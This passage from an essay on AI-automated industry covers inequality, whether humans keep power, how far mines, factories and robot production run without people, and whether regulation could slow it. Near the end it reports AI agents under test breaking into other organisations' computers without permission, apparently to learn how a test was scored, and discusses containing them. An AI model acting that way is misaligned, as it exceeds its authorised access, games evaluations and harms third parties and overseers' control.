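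Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. The tax would slow growth by discouraging investment, and it would be hard to collect because owners could build new factories where taxes were lower. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), on the website Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht says he found the argument hard to follow because it depends on so many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and who really pays a tax.

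Preventing poverty would be much easier than preventing inequality. Shulman told Wiblin that some governments already spend about half of GDP. If output rose a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, the average person would be about a hundred times richer. He added that this depends on citizens still having some political influence or on those in charge being willing to share.

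In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One of the most important here is that people would keep owning the machines. A critic who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* commented under Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems, not people, would probably own most capital. He cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which argues that new kinds of capital would appear too quickly for people to buy a share of them all, and that AI systems would know better than people which ones to buy.

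Davidson answers that people could have AI invest for them. Someone replied that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. But the same rules would probably keep out most AI systems too, so the rules are better evidence that rich investors would pull ahead than that machines would end up owning everything.

Public ownership could spread the income more widely. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander hoped governments or charities might give every citizen a few shares. Davidson suggests the state could give people money to invest but let them spend only the returns, so their income would not depend on a new political decision every year. Trammell and Patel consider a state that owns all the machines, lets AI-run businesses compete and pays everyone in cash.

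These arrangements could pay people the same income and still leave them with different amounts of power. A government could cancel a cash payment with one law. Voting shares would let people replace a company's directors, though the mine's shareholders had such votes too. Trammell and Patel therefore think the main reason to spread private ownership, instead of letting the state own everything, is to keep power widely distributed.

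### Power without usefulness

Retired people are a powerful group of voters in many democracies, so individuals can evidently keep political power after they stop being economically useful. It is less clear that a whole population could, because pensioners live among people who still work, pay taxes and serve in the police.

Goldstein and Salib think democracy would survive. They reject the comparison with oil states because the theory behind it is about governments that get their money from abroad and need few people to collect it. A government that taxed AI would depend on the citizens who owned the machines, and those owners could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. If one company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib expect it would be politically easy for voters to seize or regulate the company, since its owners would have so few votes.

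Taxing private owners would keep the state dependent on them. But a strike by the owners would protect them, not people who live on government payments, and it would work only if the owners could switch the machines off. A majority in parliament could vote to seize a company, but it would need police who could enforce the decision against the company's own robots.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that redistribution would keep people as the economy's main customers, so companies would continue to make what people want. Their argument depends on how much output is reinvested. If nine-tenths of it went into new mines and factories, people's spending would guide only the other tenth.

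Elections would need protection too. If every AI system had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the result. Goldstein and Salib suggest excluding systems that simply do what a particular person wants, and limiting the combined vote of the others. These rules are sensible, but people would have to adopt them while they still had a majority of the votes.

Trammell and Patel write that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being needed for production. If technology made dangerous weapons cheap, rulers would have to listen to people whose work they did not need. Trammell and Patel hope people could keep enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to cause a disaster. They compare losing the power that comes from work to the decline of physical labor, after which people had to find other ways to stay fit.

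The critic who commented on their essay found this unconvincing, because biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, it would give rulers a reason to keep the population small and closely watched. This is a strong objection, because a government that feared its citizens and did not need them would have little reason to leave them free.

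People might remain useful even if AI could do everything better. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires him because her own time is worth more in court. Goldstein and Salib argue that people could likewise earn high wages by doing work that would otherwise take AI away from more valuable tasks. But if a shortage of energy or land limited the number of AI workers, people would have to compete with them for those resources, and human wages might not be enough to live on.

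### Freedom from necessity

Machine labour could give people more choice in their own lives than they have ever had. *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None* (Cordelli, 2026) outlines the radical republican criticism of capitalism, which concerns the power some people hold over others. Ownership lets some people control other people's work, and those who own nothing have to work for those who do. A secure income from machines would let anyone turn down a job. But if an official or a company could stop the income at will, people would be under that official's or company's power instead of an employer's.

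In an economy of human workers, one person's free time often depends on someone else's labour. In Shulman's example, if everyone earned about the same, a full-time nanny would cost a parent's entire wage. A robot nanny could look after a child day and night and teach the child individually, while the parents decided how attached the child should become to the robot. Shulman thinks the Earth could power 50,000 AI workers per person. At $100 an hour, they would do about $44 billion of work per person each year.

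A tiny fraction of that would free people from most of the work they do only because they must. Someone who needed help at night could live at home without exhausting a relative. A reader of Alexander's essay imagined a "second Renaissance" in which everyone made art and invented things without having to sell them.

Handing decisions to AI need not reduce this freedom. Davidson thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to let well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. A passenger who cannot fly a plane relies on a pilot to get where she wants to go. She still controls the journey as long as she chooses the destination and can change her mind before the next flight.

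Money alone would not make people free. In Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalism in Our Attention Economy* (2022), the investor Albert Wenger calls for informational and psychological freedom as well as economic freedom. Someone with a generous income and an AI companion that flattered her might have plenty of free time but not know much about what was happening outside her home. With a truthful adviser, she would know if a company planned to cover the surrounding countryside with solar panels, but to stop it she would also need a vote that the company and its machines obeyed.

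## How much of the chain already runs without people

People still do some of the work at every stage of making a robot, from digging up the copper for its motors to designing the next model. How much they do matters for human control as well as growth, because AI systems cannot do without people if the supply chain needs tens of millions of workers. Machines have taken over the most work where tasks are repetitive and a company can rebuild the site to suit them. They do much less of the repair, construction and hardware design.

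### Mines

Haul trucks, which carry ore out of open-pit mines, are the clearest success. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* counts 5,684 autonomous trucks in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* gives a total of just over 3,800 a year earlier, and the trade website Mining Technology reported that 2,090 of those were in China. The world's fleet therefore grew by about half in a year, but the fleet outside China grew by only about 8%. GlobalData also counts "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers.

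Penny Langford reports in the mining publication Skillings that the supplier EACON claims to have put its self-driving system on more than 3,500 trucks, but she notes that no one has independently audited the company's figures. If all the trucks were in China, they would make up about nine-tenths of GlobalData's count for the country, leaving surprisingly few for EACON's competitors.

Drilling is being automated more slowly. Mines had 382 autonomous blast-hole drills in May 2025 (GlobeNewswire, *Global Mining Autonomous Surface Blast hole Drills Development Research Report*, 2025) and 426 by June 2026 (GlobalData, *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026). At that rate the number would double in about seven years.

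Most mines have barely begun to automate. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* estimates that 4.2% of the world's mining trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, autonomous-ready or remote-controlled, up from less than 1% in 2020. The share that operates without a driver must be lower, because people drive the remote-controlled machines. Ten mines have 30% of the equipment in that 4.2%, and one Chinese coal mine has 420 driverless trucks.

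Evans explains that trucks are easier to automate because they repeat the same routes in a controlled area, whereas drilling, blasting and repairs are less predictable. Automating trucks still takes a lot of preparation. Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Fleet Conversion Fully Implemented* (2025) describes how the company spent two and a half years converting an Arizona copper mine to a fleet of 33 driverless trucks. It had to build a command centre, upgrade the communications network, widen the roads and close off an area where the trucks would rarely meet people.

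Those trucks no longer have drivers, but people still operate the shovels that load them. By September 2025, 217 of the mine's drivers had found other jobs with the company. About 80 of them now operate shovels and other equipment, and 15 work on the autonomous system. In Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark*, a superintendent says the system depends on pit technicians, builders and controllers.

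The mining company Rio Tinto coordinates trucks, trains and drills in Australia's Pilbara region from a centre more than 1,500 kilometres away, much as the NASA team planned to run its lunar factory from Earth. More than 90% of the company's trucks in the Pilbara are autonomous.

The people in charge may become less able to step in when something goes wrong. Sharon Parker, who studies the effect of technology on work, told Evans that operators can become complacent and miss faults, much as pilots lost flying skills when they relied too much on autopilots. Airlines now require pilots to practise, and mines may need to require the same of their operators. Enrolment in mining engineering courses in Australia has fallen by more than 60% in ten years.

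Copper One, a mine and refinery in Utah, is the most ambitious attempt to automate the whole path from ore to metal. Its owner, Mariana Minerals (2026), restarted mining in April with driverless trucks, autonomous drills and robot dogs that patrol the site. Software adjusts the chemicals in the refinery and warns of faults. The company calls it the world's only "autonomous-first" mine and refinery, but describes fully autonomous mining as a goal, and operators still monitor the drills. Mariana plans to produce 50,000 tonnes of copper a year there by 2030, about 0.2% of what the world mines now.

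### Mills and factories

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the production floor, so it does not need lighting. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, describes two such sites in north-eastern China. At one, an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, two large mills grind rock while robots inspect and clean the building. Staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

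The other site belongs to Shenyang Machine Tool, which has automated three workshops. At ten at night, more than ten large machines cut metal parts with hardly anyone present, while driverless carts bring the workpieces and robot arms load them. Automating this site matters more for replication than automating most factories, because new factories of every kind need machine tools. A manager says that one worker used to look after one or two machines and that production has become 50% more efficient. If he means output per worker, each part still takes two-thirds as much human labour as before.

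Most unattended factories still need people every day. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble runs 15 sites with nobody present for several hours at a time, often at night (Stockman, *Procter & Gamble to increase factory shifts without humans to cut costs*). It began with a Gillette razor factory in Berlin in 2024 and plans to add more sites in 2027. In November 2026 the company said it would cut the workforce that makes and supplies its products by 20 to 30% by 2030. That workforce is now about 65,000 people, including contractors, so roughly 45,000 to 52,000 would remain.

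Carmakers are trying a similar approach. Daniele Nadalin of the consulting firm McKinsey visited a Chinese factory owned by the electric-car company NIO and saw a section where robots move materials, weld, paint and assemble. In Infobae's *Robots de punta a punta, así funcionan las fábricas oscuras de autos* (2026), he estimates that this much automation can make a factory two to three times as productive. But people still design, program and repair the systems, check quality and manage production.

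The phone maker Xiaomi says its factory in Beijing runs day and night without production workers and can make up to 10 million phones a year, according to Business Today's *‘So much to learn from China!’*. The article also says the factory can make one phone every second, but that would come to more than 31 million a year. New Atlas gives a rate of about one every three seconds, which fits the figure of 10 million.

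Xiaomi's founder says the company has automated all the "key processes", but that doesn't tell us what the other processes are. A company video shows a few people in the control room. Even if nobody entered the production area, Xiaomi's factory would still depend on suppliers of chips, screens and batteries, so its closure (the share of its needs that it can supply itself) would be low.

### Robots that make robots

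The world makes many robots, but few can do varied physical work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many robots were made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
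| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time for robot production is about three years, but that average combines very different machines. Production of humanoids is growing fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because they cannot yet do much useful work. Robotic arms do useful work in car and electronics factories, and their production is growing much more slowly.

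Gears will limit the number of humanoids before most other parts do. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a precise gearbox, called a reducer, to turn more slowly and lift more. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière use as their example needs six planetary reducers, four cycloidal ones and some of a third type. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made now, but it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, leaving none for other industries.

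Manufacturers could raise this limit. Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. More complex robots would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 powered joints in each hand. If the whole industry copied this design, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and today's supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots a year.

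Tesla's production target depends on a larger supply of reducers. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that Optimus production lines have started in California and that Elon Musk expects to reach as many as 20,000 robots a week by 2027. That would be about a million a year, twice as many as the world's current supply of reducers could support even if Tesla bought them all. Musk also admits that engineers are still working on the design and that the robots struggle to do varied tasks on their own.

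Replacing the people who assemble robots would remove only a small part of the labour that goes into making them. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. Much more of the work probably goes into producing the metal, gears, motors and chips. A factory where robots assembled robots could therefore open years before a self-replicating production system existed.

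Several companies say they have opened factories where robots build robots. The German parts maker Schaeffler has one in Taicang, China, where five or six humanoid robots assemble parts for the joints of other humanoids. They sort and join the pieces, then inspect, label and pack the finished parts. In Factor Automotor's *Scaheffler inaugura en China su primera planta con robots que fabrican robots*, Schaeffler's chief operating officer calls this a closed manufacturing cycle, although the robots make only some of a robot's parts and use materials from elsewhere.

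Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that UBTech's factory in Liuzhou, China, can make 10,000 humanoids a year. According to the headline, robots build one every ten minutes, but UBTech says only that robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. At that rate, the factory would reach its yearly capacity in about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, which looks more like a normal day shift than round-the-clock production.

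The Chinese carmaker XPENG claims to have begun automated production of its IRON humanoids, according to Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026). Koetsier (2026) describes a factory owned by Agile Robots in similar terms in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*. The claims about Schaeffler, UBTech and XPENG come from the companies themselves. An outside inspector could test them by counting the people on each production line, including those who fix its mistakes, and by tracing where the parts come from.

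Independent researchers Denain and Rivière confirm only that robotic arms already help to make other robots. They leave this effect out of their forecasts because they expect it to matter only after companies have put many capable robots to work. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*, an article on Chinese robot makers, reports that humanoids are still far slower and less reliable than people, and that ordinary robotic arms are cheaper and more efficient. Fixed robotic arms may therefore be the machines most likely to make robots in the next few years.

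### Repairs and construction

An unattended factory stops when something breaks that its machines can't fix. Procter & Gamble's sites can run for several hours without staff, which helps on a night shift but is far from enough for an economy without people. Sensors can warn that a bearing is wearing out, as the software at Copper One does for refinery equipment, but a person still has to open the machine and replace the bearing.

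Repairs are difficult for robots because faults vary. Binder notes that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These tasks require flexible control, but mistakes usually do little harm. A robot that repairs a gearbox may have to remove a rusted bolt, identify the damaged part and put everything back correctly. If the job takes 50 steps and the robot completes each one correctly 99% of the time, it finishes the repair without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 95%.

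Robots that noticed and corrected their own mistakes could do better. The relevant figure is therefore how often they complete ordinary repairs in working mines and factories without help. The number of driverless trucks is a poor substitute, because a fleet can grow quickly while human mechanics keep it running.

Building new factories also depends on people. Denain and Rivière estimate that a Tesla-sized factory takes 2,000 workers to build, and that the 20 factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000. Construction could take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in Western countries. Workers then have to install and test precision equipment and develop the production process, which is often harder than putting up the building.

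Mariana Minerals uses software to plan construction at Copper One and track its progress. This could shorten delays, but the software does not do physical work such as pouring concrete. Automation also creates construction work at first, such as building the new roads and command centre in Arizona.

### Invention

AI has made more progress in developing software than in designing physical machines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind this figure, so the figure needs an outside check. People could rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' scores.

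Leading a project also does not guarantee a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two then unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model ended much the same way.

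Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents that produced good research half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But the study does show that an agent can write the code and run the experiments for a whole project and still reach a conclusion that experts do not accept. The 26% figure may combine the ability to carry out a project with the ability to draw sound conclusions from it.

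Some robot makers want their machines to improve themselves. The Chinese company Unitree is developing a system called Rehearsal, in which AI writes the robots' code and creates simulations to test it. TechRadar reports that people will still give feedback and judge performance. If Rehearsal works, Unitree's existing robots could become more capable without new hardware.

A robot's body is harder to improve than its software. Someone has to build a new gear or hand, wear it out in tests and change the factory that makes it. Tesla's engineers are still improving the safety and reliability of Optimus as the company starts production. A chain that improved only its software could make its robots more useful, but it would depend on people to develop every new part.

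### Management

Software already coordinates machines at many of these sites. At Xiaomi's phone factory, it receives data from thousands of sensors, and at Copper One, it combines information from the trucks, drills and refinery. People set the goals, decide what to do when the software fails, and choose whether to expand the site, close it or change what it produces.

Running a small shop is one test of whether AI can take on more of this work. Binder says that watching Claude run one is like watching a child with a lemonade stand. That is only an impression, but the test is revealing because no single task is especially hard, yet the manager has to set prices, reorder stock and turn down bad deals for months, and each mistake leaves less money to correct the next one. Binder has also tried and failed to automate his own research job.

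Forethought expects AI to direct workers before robots replace them, but mines such as Bagdad and those in the Pilbara have so far replaced drivers with machines first and kept people directing the work. Software companies may follow the order Forethought expects, since their employees do mostly mental work. If both trends continue, the last people in the chain could be mechanics, builders and the managers who decide what the chain is for.

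### Signs that closure is near

| Link | Degree of automation | Missing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless trucks at some large open-pit mines, but only about 4% of key equipment is autonomous, autonomous-ready or remote-controlled | Loading, blasting, repairs and most underground work |
| Ore processing | Staff can run some plants from a distant control room | Supervision and repairs |
| Factories | Some sites run unattended for several hours | Maintenance, programming, quality control and supply of parts |
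| Robot making | Arms help to make robots, and companies report humanoids assembling parts | Most parts and materials, and much of the assembly |
| Repairs | Software predicts some faults | Hands-on repair of varied faults |
| Construction | Software plans and tracks some projects | Building work, installation and testing |
| Invention | Claude leads 26% of AI research at Anthropic, by its own models' ratings | Reliable judgement of results, and physical design and testing |
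| Management | Software coordinates machines within a site | Setting goals, investing and running a business for long periods |

The steps that still rely most on people matter most for closure. Another thousand driverless trucks would let machines move more ore, but would not bring closure much nearer if every truck still needed a human mechanic. Sales of humanoid robots could also be a misleading measure of progress, because a research laboratory may buy one that never does productive work.

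A better sign would be a large factory that ran for months without anyone entering it, while robots handled repairs and product changes. Inspectors would need to count the people in control rooms and at outside contractors, since a company can empty its factory floor by moving the work elsewhere. Cotra has proposed counting the people the AI industry cannot do without, which would apply the same test to a whole supply chain. If that number fell quickly while output rose, machines would be replacing people instead of just making them more productive.

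Another warning sign would be unattended plants making difficult parts, such as reducers, machine tools and chips, and using them to build more such plants. The chain would then no longer depend on people at some of its most important bottlenecks. Growth in robot assembly alone would be weaker evidence, because the supply of gears could still limit production.

The strongest evidence would be a second factory built by the first. Robots would have to prepare the site, install the machines, find the faults and bring the factory to full production without help from human specialists. If that factory then built a third in the same way, using parts and materials from other unattended plants, the chain would be close to running without people.

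## Whether anyone could slow or stop it

Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out of an automated economy, but he thinks stopping it would be very hard. If one American state bans the robots, companies will build in the next state, which will collect the profits. If the United States gives up the technology and China does not, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI to run them. Any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years, so the temptation would remain, and Binder expects that some country would give in.

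Carl Shulman, speaking to Wiblin, made a similar argument. He concedes that rich countries often block construction. In New York and San Francisco, legal limits on building have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. But he expects some governments to turn their countries into regulatory havens, as the United Arab Emirates did when it built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi. If the United States refused to allow construction that could raise incomes a hundredfold, the Emirates could allow it instead. Stricter governments would then come under pressure to relax their rules, and cheap AI lawyers would help companies handle the remaining paperwork.

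Rules that only raise costs may not slow growth much. According to the notes to a podcast by Binder and Moorhouse, output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. This is plausible, because Binder's figures come from American industry, which already pays for permits, safety inspections and pollution controls. A limit on the number of power plants would slow growth much more, because a company could not get round it by spending more.

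Dictatorships might find it easier to expand their industry. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. One possible reason is that a dictator could order the country to invest 60 to 90% of its output during the transition, as the planner in Binder's model does, while voters would probably reject this. Hiebert, in *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*, expects public anxiety about robots to cause the most trouble in open societies, where power is spread among many people. However, a dictator can also stop an industry quickly. In 2021 China's government closed most of the country's private tutoring companies within months.

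### What a country loses by holding back

Binder's example of two equal economies shows how fast a gap could open. One reinvests all of its output and grows at a rate of 0.80 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. The table shows their output as a multiple of the starting level.

| Years | Reinvests everything | Reinvests half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
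| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The slower country has some means of defence at first, because it can use the other half of its output. If it spent a fifth of its output on weapons for two years, its arsenal would be worth about 60% of a year's original output. The faster country would have built no weapons by then, but once its factories had switched to making them, it could match that arsenal in a little over six weeks. The danger to the slower country therefore depends on how quickly its rival's factories could switch and whether the slower country would notice in time.

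A late start could matter more than a low rate of saving. If two economies double in size every year, one that starts a year late stays at half the leader's size. If the doubling time then falls to three months, the same delay leaves it at a sixteenth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that accelerating growth could eventually let the leader produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms, though only if it tried hard to do so.

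New technology might spread fast enough for other countries to catch up with the leader. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one participant thought that preventing that spread would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that spies and leaks work at human speed, so they could not keep up with a country whose technology advanced 100 times faster than normal. RAND, an American research organisation, warns governments against overreacting to a lead that will fade and against overlooking one that will last. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a permanent lead might abandon restraint needlessly.

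A country can safely fall behind its rivals if it can still defend itself. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination between states, and a strong advantage for defenders. Nuclear weapons already give some states such an advantage. The American economy is several times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's warheads still deter an attack. This is evidence against the idea, which Davidson and MacAskill also discuss, that twice a rival's GDP could bring military dominance. But a country with hundreds of times its rival's output might be able to build defences that made a small nuclear arsenal useless.

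### Land, fuel and imported machines

Binder writes that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere", but a small country that started one would soon run short of land and fuel. Covering all of the United Arab Emirates, about 84,000 square kilometres, with Binder's solar panels would supply about 3.3 terawatts, roughly 20 times what the country uses now. Shulman's hundredfold rise in income would take about 15 terawatts if energy use rose in step. Supplying that much from oil and gas would use up the country's entire reserves in about two years.

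Nuclear power or imported fuel could make up the difference, and energy use might rise more slowly than income. But a haven would also have to import copper, iron ore and the lithography machines that only ASML makes. Countries that had agreed on limits could refuse to sell them. Some goods get past such embargoes, and Russia has bought Western electronics through other countries since 2022. An embargo could still slow growth without stopping every shipment, because an economy that doubles every year has to double its imports every year too.

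China could not be contained in this way. It makes more than half of the world's steel, refines most of its rare earth metals and has vast amounts of coal and land. The United States has similar advantages in energy and land. The argument that someone would say yes is much stronger for a few large countries like these than for small havens, so an agreement among those few could achieve a great deal.

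Cheating on such an agreement would be hard to hide. One terawatt of Binder's panels would cover 25,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sardinia, and anyone could see them in satellite photographs. A plant that enriches uranium for bombs, by contrast, can fit inside a mountain. Software and robot designs are much easier to conceal, but they give a country no industrial advantage until it builds something with them.

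Factories, especially chip factories, take a long time to build, which also gives other governments warning. The delay helps them only while a country still needs outside suppliers, because an embargo would have no effect on a self-replicating production system. They would therefore have the most leverage before anyone completed one.

### Restraint in the past

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful environmental treaty, shows what helps countries keep to agreed limits. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and countries have since cut their production and use by about 99%. Only a few companies made these chemicals, and they could develop affordable substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, much of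 which they later traced to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply over the next two years.

Climate agreements have had much less effect, partly because giving up fossil fuels costs a country far more than changing the gas in its refrigerators. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and pays no penalty for missing it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1992, when governments signed the first climate treaty, though these agreements may have slowed the rise.

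The podcast Clearer Thinking discusses lessons about restraint from nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and changes to inherited human genes. Nuclear weapons show that a treaty can limit who has a technology without limiting how much of it they build. Only nine states have the bomb, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, but the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads between them. A treaty on automated industry could fail in the same way if it kept small countries out while the largest ones raced to build more.

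Nuclear power shows that countries can hold back an industry without a treaty. Public opposition and strict rules stopped most new reactors in several rich countries for decades. But coal and gas were often cheaper, so restraint cost those countries little, whereas refusing robots could cost a country most of its potential income. That makes automated industry more like fossil fuels, which are expensive to give up, than ozone-destroying chemicals. However, it relies on a few suppliers of chips and machine tools, which makes it easier to control than coal.

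### What governments and companies did in 2026

Texas went furthest towards restricting physical construction. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's power grid, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that ERCOT, the grid operator, responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large power users and no longer allowing data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, with no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

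Some construction permits got through anyway. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that two campaign groups noticed them in October. The agency said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper so that staff could check each application.

The agency began issuing permits again on 16 November, although ERCOT's findings are not due until 10 December. SpaceX has since received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the separate grid pause had ended. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, has promised to keep data centre projects paused until legislators pass stricter rules.

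This shows that a government can act within a day to stop new machines from getting grid power. It also weakens Binder's argument slightly, because voters in a state that had welcomed data centres turned against them despite the money. But Texans objected mainly to the effects on electricity, water and pollution, and the pauses did not apply to mines, smelters or robot factories. Other states remained open to developers, so counting the projects that moved there would be a good way to test Binder's prediction. If the rest of the world had been doubling every year, it would have grown by about 28% between Abbott's first order and ERCOT's report.

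AI companies have paused some of their own training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training. These decisions show that companies can stop profitable work when they are worried enough. The pauses might delay the AI that an automated economy needs, but they did not limit the construction of data centres, mines or robots.

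The White House accord of 29 September did not limit construction either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Nvidia is the signatory most closely linked to industry, but an auditor and a committee would not limit how many chips it sells.

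The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would hold their first meeting by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover testing of advanced models, human judgement and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the November summit in Shenzhen, he said the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

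None of these topics concerns how many factories or weapons either country builds. The incident channel might help indirectly, because governments that can warn each other about a dangerous system can more easily discuss limits on industry. But even under a written promise to keep people in charge of firing weapons, both countries could mass-produce them.

Several incidents in 2026 raised doubts about whether companies can control their AI systems. AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computers without permission. In the largest case, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. METR's investigation in August found that those agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, which suggests that agents can take unauthorised actions without having a larger plan.

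These incidents are relevant to factories because computers run much of the equipment. An agent that broke into a factory's control system might stop the machines, damage them or change what they made. But the incidents do not show that AI could build a factory or keep one running against its owners' wishes. People still deliver the materials, repair the machines and control the power supply. OpenAI also contained its agents once it knew what they had done. Containing agents would be much harder if robots did all the work.

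### What limits would need

Energy is the most useful thing to limit because every factory needs it. Suppose governments capped power from fuels and reactors at 100 terawatts worldwide, five times what people now use from all sources. According to the waste heat formula, this heat would directly warm the Earth by less than 0.1°C, although burning fossil fuels would need a separate limit. The cap would allow 12,500 watts per person, more than the average American uses today.

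Checking the cap would be fairly easy, because inspectors can meter fuel and satellites can detect the heat from large power plants. Dividing it among countries would be much harder. India has about 18% of the world's people but uses only about 6% of its energy, so it would want shares based on population, while the United States would prefer shares based on present use. An economy that doubled every year would reach the cap in a little over two years. Governments would therefore have to agree on the shares before the boom, when nobody knew who would lead it.

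A cap on fuels and reactors would not restrict solar power, so it would have to be combined with a limit on the land that solar farms cover. If that limit were 2% of the world's land, Binder's panels would supply about 120 terawatts. Satellites could monitor compliance at low cost, but deciding which land to use would be difficult, as would protecting people who live on it without legal title. Each government would also have to enforce the limit against its own most profitable companies. O'Neill and colleagues want caps as part of a move away from growth, but a government that only wanted to avoid a disaster could adopt them too.

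Governments could also require human approval for every new plant, and officials could keep up even if growth were very fast. If each approval took 500 hours of work, a million plants a year would need about 250,000 officials, and an automated economy would have plenty of people free to do the job. The greater risk is that officials would let software decide, or would approve plants they did not understand. The permits that slipped through in Texas show that officials need to check their filing systems.

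The timing of the approval would matter too, because companies that needed permission only to start building could apply years ahead and avoid most of the delay. Applications pile up easily, as they have in Texas, where requests to connect to the grid total an estimated 474 GW, about five times the most power the grid has ever supplied (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). In September the grid operator, ERCOT, excluded 373 projects, which made up almost two-thirds of that demand, from its first study.

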